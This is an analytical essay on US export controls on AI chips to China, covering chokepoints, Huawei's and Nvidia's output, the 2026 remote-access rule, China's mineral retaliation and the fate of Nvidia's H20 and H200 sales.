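With a queue, the ban seems to cost the seller nothing for the first two years. In the third year, the seller loses twice as much as the buyer. By the fifth year, neither side has any leverage because the buyer no longer needs the chips. The seller has lost a fifth of its sales and may have to compete with the new chip in other countries.

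The table assumes that the buyer would never have developed its own chip without the ban. If the buyer would have done so on the same schedule anyway, the company would have lost many of those sales even without the ban. The ban would then cost the company $300,000 with no queue, or $90,000 with a queue that lasts two years. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* recounts the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that economic measures should be judged against what would have happened without them. Here, that means estimating how much of the buyer's progress the ban caused.

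The example favors the buyer because it assumes the seller's chip never improves. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's best chip in five years would be about 11 times as fast as today's, so a country that had only matched today's chip by then would be far behind.

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that constant improvement in chips will make American chip controls last longer than China's controls on rare earths. Camba, who favours the chip controls, compares the two on five criteria: how long the leverage lasts, how hard the product is to replace, how precisely a cut-off hits its target, whether each use weakens the leverage, and how well the country using it can sustain it. High mineral prices attract new mines and refineries, whereas each new generation of chips reopens the gap that a rival has been closing. Camba also argues that Chinese purchases of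 permitted chips help pay for the next generation, which supports limited sales rather than a complete ban.

### When a high market share is not a chokepoint

Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls* (2024), argues that market shares can overstate a country's power to coerce. American technology accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world market for chip-design software, and American companies have about 90 per cent of the market for several kinds of machine that deposit material on wafers. Dallas calls a chokepoint based on such shares a "mirage" unless two conditions both hold. The supply chain must be linear, so that the buyer cannot reach the final product without passing through the controlled stage, and the final product must be essential to the buyer's goals.

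Many products can work with more than one kind of chip. Dallas cites a suggestion that Huawei could redesign its 5G base stations to use 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. During a chip shortage, Tesla rewrote its cars' software within weeks to use chips that were easier to get. Chinese companies are also investing in RISC-V, an open-source chip architecture that American export controls do not cover.

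The final product may not be essential either. The October 2022 controls were meant to limit China's access to large amounts of computing power, and owning Nvidia chips is only one way to get it. Dallas pointed out in 2024 that Chinese companies could train AI models in data centres abroad, or connect more of the simpler chips at a higher cost. BIS tried to close the first route with its November 2026 remote-access rule.

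Dallas also compares Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese companies that the United States put under controls at about the same time. American suppliers had similarly high market shares in the inputs each company needed. Huawei designed its own chips with licensed American software and relied on foreign factories to make them. Suppliers could cut off the software immediately and the finished chips soon afterwards. Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 636 billion.

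SMIC lost access to advanced new machines and to the American engineers who serviced its old ones, but it could keep using the machines already installed in its factories. Its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion three years later, as Chinese companies that had lost foreign suppliers turned to it. It also made 7-nanometre chips with its older machines, though inefficiently.

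The controls probably do not explain all of SMIC's growth, because a chip shortage raised demand in the same period. Dallas also expected SMIC to struggle more than Huawei later. SMIC's older machines would not be able to make chips more advanced than 5-nanometre ones, and the company would depend on state support, while Huawei could move into software and cloud computing. SMIC is therefore an exception to the rule that leverage is greatest at the start. Because machines last for years, refusing to sell new ones may do little harm at first and more as the old ones wear out or become outdated.

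Dallas's example of a true chokepoint is Google's Android operating system. Nearly all Google products had stopped working in China by 2014, but 78 per cent of mobile devices there still used Android in 2021. Although Android is open-source, Google keeps control because a rival would have to attract the millions of people who use Android and write apps for it. When US controls forced Google to withhold its updates and apps from Huawei, Huawei's phones became unattractive to customers outside China.

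AI accelerators are closer to a true chokepoint than the chips in a base station. Developers can use weaker chips, but they need many more of them, and Huawei's output is still small. Dallas's objection applies more strongly to the controls as a whole, because Chinese companies rented Nvidia's chips abroad despite its market share. A high market share is a good reason to look for a chokepoint, but it does not show how much the buyer would lose after redesigning its products, renting computing power or using the machines it already has.

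### Governments and companies can want opposite things

When a government uses its leverage over a foreign country, its own companies can bear the cost. In the worked example with no queue, the company loses $120,000 a year from the ban. Its government loses only the tax on that profit, and gains whatever the ban adds to national security. If the government allowed the sales but took 25 per cent of the price, and the price stayed the same, it would collect $50,000 and the company would keep $70,000 of profit, so a ban would then cost them both money.

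A foreign market can be a tiny part of a country's economy but a fifth of one company's sales. A government that looks strong by Bhattathiripad and Veetil's measure can therefore face fierce opposition from a few companies at home. Clayton and colleagues expect economic coercion to attract intense lobbying for this reason. Dallas quotes a study of sanctions that describes the burden on exporters as "a discriminatory, sector-specific, and therefore unfair tax". He adds that the harm to exporters is greater than their lost sales, because companies also learn from their customers and partners.

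Companies can resist by adapting their products, as Nvidia did when it designed slower chips for China. Dallas also cites an analyst's report that KLA, an American maker of chip equipment, was considering removing American content from its machines to escape US controls.

The same conflict exists on the buyer's side. Alibaba wants the best chips it can get now, but the Chinese government may prefer it to buy Huawei's so that Huawei gains experience and income. In Liu and Yang's model, a company does not consider how its purchases add to its country's dependence on a rival, so it imports more from the rival than its government would like. The government can respond by taxing imports or subsidising domestic production.

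In the same model, companies also export too little to a rival country, because they ignore the power that its dependence would give their own government. American officials who restrict Nvidia worry instead that it would sell too much. Liu and Yang count the leverage that a sale creates but not what the customer can do with the product. If a chip could train military AI systems, a government may care more about how the customer would use it than about the leverage from selling it.

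A government has more leverage if it can make its companies act together. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance drive up the price of scarce chips if they bid against each other, but if the Chinese government told all three to stop buying, Nvidia would lose their orders at once. Sellers also lose leverage when they don't act together, because a supplier in one country can take orders that a supplier in another has to refuse, which is called backfilling. If Applied Materials had to turn down an order from a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron could profit by filling it unless Japan imposed the same restriction.

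## The argument that cutting off supply is enough

If the United States and its allies control something that China cannot replace, they may not need to influence buyers at all. Supporters of strict export controls make this case for AI chips. Their argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, requires large numbers of advanced chips.
2. American and allied companies control stages of production that those chips must pass through.
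3. China cannot build replacements in time.
4. Governments can enforce the controls.
5. China cannot impose an equal cost in return.

If all five are true, China will still have some computing power, but much less than the United States, whatever buyers in other countries do. Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, wants tighter controls on chipmaking machines. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, he judges these controls by the size of the American lead rather than by whether China can make advanced chips at all. The argument therefore also depends on how long the lead has to last.

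### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

Brown names computing power, algorithms and data as three inputs to AI. Computing power is the easiest of these for a government to restrict, because it comes from physical products that few companies can make. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who also supports the controls, adds that developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

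Chinese developers' experience supports this. According to Hindustan Times, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told reporters that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek began to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more chips for training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released its Kimi K3 model in July. A developer that lacks chips can therefore lose customers as well as struggle to build better models.

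Critics reply that developers can learn to manage with fewer chips. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that Chinese companies have responded to the export restrictions by innovating. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its existing chips can do the work of twice as many. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation.

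But American developers can use efficient methods too. If they have ten times as much computing power and both sides halve what a model requires, their advantage is still ten to one. Distillation also helps less with pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities and is the most expensive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that distillation mainly affects the later refinement of a model, while limits on computing power have more effect on pretraining.

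Efficiency matters more if the aim is to keep China from a particular capability. If a military application needs a model of a certain quality, more efficient training will eventually bring that model within China's reach, however many chips the United States has. Export controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing a specific use.

### The machines that allied companies control

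The firmest chokepoint is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the policy remarkably successful. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* ranks lithography, where Dutch and Japanese companies dominate, as the main chokepoint in China's AI chip supply. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers, where American and Japanese companies dominate, come second. The United States therefore depends on other governments to restrict exports of the most important equipment.

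Chinese chipmakers have instead used the previous generation of machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water to make finer patterns. A factory can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing each of the finest layers in several passes, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Ball (2025) testified to the US House of Representatives that China depends on ASML's immersion machines for all of its advanced AI chip production, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

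ASML still sells many of these machines to China. Brown estimates that China imported about 90 immersion systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. The Dutch government requires licences for many immersion models but lets certain Chinese companies buy the NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chip. Brown considers that model good enough to make 7-nanometre processors and an earlier generation of HBM. Ball told Congress that Chinese firms stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

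Allied companies therefore control the chokepoint, but their governments have restricted only some sales, and a later ban would not undo those already made.

Supporters of the argument want to close the gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill that four senators introduced in April 2026. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would first give the US government 150 days after the bill became law to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions, a period that could be extended by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself, including immersion DUV machines.

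The bill would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories, and the department would normally refuse them. This could affect machines that China already has, because chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to keep production running. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* also recommends limits on servicing, along with a presumption of denial for the whole of China. If a rule covers only named factories, a company can buy a machine for one factory and use it in another.

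The bill faces three main objections. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. A ban meant for AI chips could therefore make many other products more expensive. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese rival could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. And the allies may not cooperate, partly because their companies would lose sales. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. In early December Congress had still not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill.

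### Whether China can build replacements in time

Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total, including other models, at about 1.5 million chips. Epoch's breakdown by memory type shows how much of that production still depends on foreign parts.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
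|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips would provide as much as 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and Nvidia's are on average more than six times as powerful.

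Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Processor manufacturing is under strain too. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cited a Maybank analyst as saying that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC makes many other kinds of chip, so the 98 per cent figure does not show that its capacity limits Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 at 7 nanometres or below in 2026. This supports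 Epoch AI's view that memory is the scarcer input. The long waits, whatever their cause, are better evidence for the premise than the utilisation rate.

A chipmaker can compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, and each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, and the company plans to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. On paper, the planned system would match about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 17 racks.

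Huawei can't connect 8,192 chips as freely as Nvidia connects 72. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and then joins eight groups. Data travelling between distant chips shares links with other traffic, so the system slows down unless software keeps most communication between nearby chips. Some models suit this design, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many specialised parts. Huawei can spread those parts across many chips.

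DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Ascend chips, so linked systems may be adequate for frontier work. But linking chips does not increase the supply. Huawei's 750,000 latest chips would fill 91 systems of 8,192 chips each, which together would equal about 1,550 Nvidia racks on paper. Even the CloudMatrix 384 costs $8 million, more than smaller Chinese developers can afford.

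China could also find a technical route that avoids the chokepoints, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that it will try. Huawei's main candidate is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processing circuits so that SMIC would not have to print them more finely. Huawei plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030, but Nvidia is expected to stack processing circuits in 2028, using a more advanced manufacturing process.

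A bigger problem for the argument is that Nvidia's lead over Huawei may narrow with time. Chinese memory makers are expanding so quickly that Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, so its total advantage, the product of the two, would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

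After 2030, the number of lithography machines becomes more important. Brown's group calculated that China's existing machines would limit its AI chip production to about a tenth of American production through 2035, even if China used them all for AI chips and learned to make all the other equipment itself. If China kept importing machines at the recent rate, it could come close to matching American production within ten years in some scenarios. Brown considers that outcome uncertain because it also requires American growth to slow and China to prioritize AI.

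China has begun making its own immersion machines, with five planned for 2026 and around 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. Twenty would be less than a quarter of China's recent annual imports, and it is still unclear how well the machines work on advanced chips. Other kinds of equipment are easier to replace. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

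### Enforcing the controls outside China

The controls on sales did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule treats such rentals as a form of diversion, much like shipping the chips to China.

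The rule requires a licence once a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the new threshold works out as follows:

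790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The threshold allows fewer chips as they become more powerful. A B300 can perform about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 54,000. About 222 of them, or roughly three full racks, would reach the threshold. Because linked data centres count together, dividing a cluster between several buildings would not keep it under the threshold.

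BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a separate licence requirement because it sees a high risk of diversion there. It will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review. The rule thus favours American cloud companies over local ones in these countries.

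The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. It gives manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to certify for themselves that a customer's chip is not a restricted AI chip. The gap in the earlier rules had mattered because many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly came from TSMC.

The share of Chinese computing power located abroad is uncertain. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that Chinese companies get roughly 30 per cent of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates about a fifth, though ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a bigger share of the computing power developers can use to train the most advanced models.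 ChinaTalk puts that share at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that without new restrictions this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected overseas rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by then, which implies a total equivalent to about 9 million H100s. If the rule ended all rentals and nothing replaced them, Chinese companies would still have the equivalent of around 6 million H100s.

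Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot told Lin that if the company lost all overseas capacity, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about every six months.

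These predictions will come true only if BIS enforces the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will review applications case by case but, as ChinaTalk points out, has not said what factors it will consider. If it approved most applications, little would change. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department wants to enforce the rule strictly, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.

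The rule leaves Chinese companies other options. It does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, and some companies are already looking for capacity there and in Europe through local firms without obvious Chinese ties. A filing with BIS can also exempt computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, but officials would find it hard to distinguish that use from others without inspecting the work. Smugglers still bring chips into China.

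Large training clusters are harder to hide than small ones, however, and they require loans and servers from companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. The rule had an effect before BIS had penalised anyone. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. This caution could fade if BIS never punished a violation.

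Rented chips are also easier to cut off than chips inside China. Brown points out that the United States keeps its leverage over a rented chip for as long as the rental lasts, but loses it over an exported chip at delivery and has very little over a chip made in China. Enforcement will therefore matter less if Chinese companies come to rely mainly on domestic chips.

### China's power to retaliate

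China's best means of retaliation is to withhold minerals. It refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes 94 per cent of rare-earth magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). It also produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

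China has already used this power. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls. In late 2025 it restricted rare earths, which helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. The two governments then agreed a truce in which the United States paused some of its technology restrictions. This is strong evidence against the premise that China cannot do equal harm in return, at least in a short confrontation.

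On 9 November 2026, the day before the truce was due to expire, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). China's rare-earth controls remain suspended until 10 January 2027. On 24 November, the Commerce Ministry also extended the suspension of its ban on the other three minerals until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

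The ministry extended the mineral suspension a second time a week after threatening retaliation over the remote-access rule. On 17 November it accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It had announced none by 25 November. The extension was a deliberate choice, because the ministry could have let the suspension lapse without issuing any new restriction.

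China could still act on its threat despite this restraint. Xi Jinping has reasons to avoid a confrontation before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and new mineral controls would end a truce that also gives China relief from tariffs. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said that Beijing saw divisions within the American administration and would do better to negotiate with its friendlier members. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University expects China to keep the option of escalating if the next American chip measure goes further. The MATCH Act could be such a measure.

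Supporters of the controls, including Camba, reply that China's mineral power will not last. President Trump said in November that the United States would catch up within ten months. Freedom Bunker considers this too optimistic and reports that China will probably dominate the rare-earth supply chain until at least 2030. Progress on gallium also appears slow. China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, yet its share of world production in 2025 was at least as high as the 98 per cent estimated for 2022.

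Brown suggests the allies could reduce the risk by tightening controls gradually, because Beijing may be less likely to start another rare-earths crisis over losses that will appear only years later. But a gradual ban on lithography machines would let China import more of them in the meantime.

The argument also doesn't need so strict a premise. The US government can keep a control that costs the United States as much as it costs China if it thinks the security benefit is worth it. It could abandon a much cheaper control if the companies that bear the cost have enough influence. The argument depends on whether governments will keep accepting the cost, and in October 2025 the United States accepted a compromise.

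### How the controls compare with CoCom

The United States and its allies have embargoed technology before. From 1950 until 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) limited Western sales of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members shared common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto a proposed exception.

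No body like CoCom coordinates the current chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan decide for themselves what to restrict, and the United States tries to cover the gaps with its Foreign Direct Product Rule. The United States can therefore act faster than CoCom could, but its allies have not committed to follow.

Even with common control lists, CoCom's members still had commercial reasons to sell. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter limits that applied to China, and other members soon did the same. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. The US Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from the companies that had made the sale and barring the US government from buying from their parent companies for three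 years. Congress was using American demand to punish a breach of supply controls, as BIS now threatens to do with import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

The Soviet Union also tried to replace what it could not buy. Its engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, but began production only in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced a successor. China might similarly match today's Nvidia chips only after Nvidia has replaced them. Central planning also held back the Soviet computer industry, however, so CoCom was only partly responsible for the delay.

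China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was because it is much more closely tied to the economies that restrict it. The Soviet Union was never a leading customer for Western chipmaking equipment, whereas China is now the largest. Chinese companies also sell commercial products worldwide, so they can use income and experience from mature-node chips to develop advanced ones. CoCom's long life is therefore weak evidence that today's controls could last for decades.

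### Which premises hold, and for how long

Through about 2028, the argument is strongest on China's need for chips and its inability to replace them. Epoch AI's estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to approach Nvidia's output by then. Allied companies' control of lithography is also secure, though China can still buy many of the older machines. Enforcement is less certain, and its first real test will come in February, when existing data centres need permission. The weakest claim is that China cannot inflict equal harm, because its mineral controls have already helped it win a compromise.

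China's inability to make enough chips becomes much harder to rely on in the 2030s. The outcome depends partly on choices governments make now. At 90 machines a year, China could double its present stock of lithography equipment in less than four years, and a ban at that point would protect a smaller lead. China's power over minerals should also weaken as other countries build refineries, but it is not certain to weaken sooner than the allies' power over chips.

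The premises also affect one another. The more completely the allies cut off supply, the more reason Chinese companies have to invest in replacements. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he saw the latest restrictions as a "window period to grow ourselves". The restrictions can do little to increase Huawei's production in the short run, because the company already has more customers than it can supply. The effect would come later, as guaranteed demand makes it safer to invest in Chinese memory plants and lithography machines.

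## Selling to keep China dependent, and China's refusal to buy

If a ban on American chips guarantees Huawei its customers, selling China some American chips might take those customers away again. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, made this case in 2025. Their argument has three premises:

1. Chinese companies will buy American AI chips if Washington permits the sales.
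2. Those purchases slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers.
3. The United States can later use the dependence that the purchases create.

### What American sales are supposed to do

Chinese chips cannot yet match some of the H200's capabilities, particularly for training AI models with Nvidia's software, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Many AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retest some of its code. This lock-in gives the company a reason to stay with Nvidia even if a Huawei chip is almost as fast.

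The second premise follows from how chipmakers improve. If Alibaba buys an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei loses income, production experience, and a demanding customer whose engineers would have found faults in its software. American officials seem to have accepted this reasoning by December 2025. According to *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* in Tom's Hardware, they concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained unavailable to Chinese buyers.

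The third premise has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, the United States could influence China by threatening to stop selling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came close to this in July 2025, when he said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. In the weak form, the United States benefits from supplying the technology that others build on, without having to threaten anyone. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

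The second premise is doubtful in the short run. As long as Huawei has more customers than it can supply, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. American sales could still hold Huawei back more slowly, by lowering the prices it can charge, making investors less sure of future demand, or keeping developers on CUDA.

The strong form of the third premise is weakened because chips keep working for years after delivery, so the United States could only threaten to withhold future chips. China can reduce the force of that threat by stockpiling, as it did with foreign memory chips before the December 2024 restrictions.

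### Imports as a stopgap

Critics of the sales argue that the Chinese government is committed to independence in chips whatever Washington sells, and that it admits foreign chips only to cover what its own industry cannot yet make. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015, set targets for domestic chip production seven years before the October 2022 controls. If the critics are right, American sales would help Chinese developers through a shortage without doing Huawei much harm.

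Both views are consistent with some Chinese purchases, but they differ over which chips China buys and for how long. If Huang and Sacks are right, Chinese purchases should rise once Washington permits them, and domestic suppliers should lose market share. If the critics are right, Beijing should refuse the chips it can replace, ration those it cannot, and cut imports as domestic output grows.

Supporters of the sales can reply that American bans created Beijing's determination, or at least gave Chinese companies a reason to share it. Nvidia had a near-monopoly in China before the controls, despite the 2015 targets. The argument for keeping China dependent might therefore have been right in 2021 but out of date by 2025.

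### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 a new US licence requirement stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for a change, the US government said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

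By then the Chinese government had turned against the chip. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Over the following weeks officials discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese leaders and hardened their position. In September the regulator also told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

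The first premise therefore leaves out that Beijing has to permit the purchase, just as Washington has to permit the sale. But the H20 was easy to refuse because Nvidia had weakened it so much to satisfy the export rules. The H200 was harder to refuse because it is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*.

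### The H200 from approval to halt

In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS set the detailed terms in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists checks on the buyers and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, besides the cap at half of US sales and the protection for American customers' supply.

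The US government collects the 25 per cent payment as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection, pays the duty there, and then exports them to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Chinese demand looked strong. By the end of December, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 at about $27,000 each, or at least $54 billion in total. *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gave a lower figure, reporting that Nvidia expected more than one million orders. Nvidia planned to make its first deliveries, 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock, before the Lunar New Year in mid-February.

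Beijing had not approved any of these purchases. Officials from China's planning agency and its industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed. Tom's Hardware reported that the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. If that number were two, sales of 200,000 H200s would bring Chinese chipmakers orders for 400,000 chips. American sales would then support the industry they were supposed to slow. Sacks himself said in December that China was turning the chips down because it wanted semiconductor independence.

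In mid-January 2026, within days of the new American policy, Chinese customs officials blocked H200 shipments. Suppliers of parts such as circuit boards had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March, but they reportedly paused production.

Washington kept granting licences all the same, and gave ten companies permission to buy H200s.

In July Beijing relaxed its position slightly. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to import limited numbers of H200s for training. They wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running trained models. CNA, citing The Information, put the likely total at fewer than 200,000 H200s.

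The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

| Point in the process | Number of chips |
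|---|---|
| Chinese orders for H200s, as reported in December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| US approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, including AMD chips | 879,868 |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting entry, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might admit in total, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each received by November 2026 | About 10,000 |

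On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Hopper generation includes both the H20 and the H200, and Nvidia did not give separate figures. If all the revenue came from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so most of it cannot have been included in the quarter's sales.

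Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, left them out of the company's forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had already refused most deliveries.

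Nvidia was also under pressure at home, where BIS had released its remote-access rule the day before. The halt could reflect Beijing's refusal to buy, American politics or both. The ten months before the halt are better evidence of what Beijing wanted, because China was restricting imports even though Washington was willing to license the exports.

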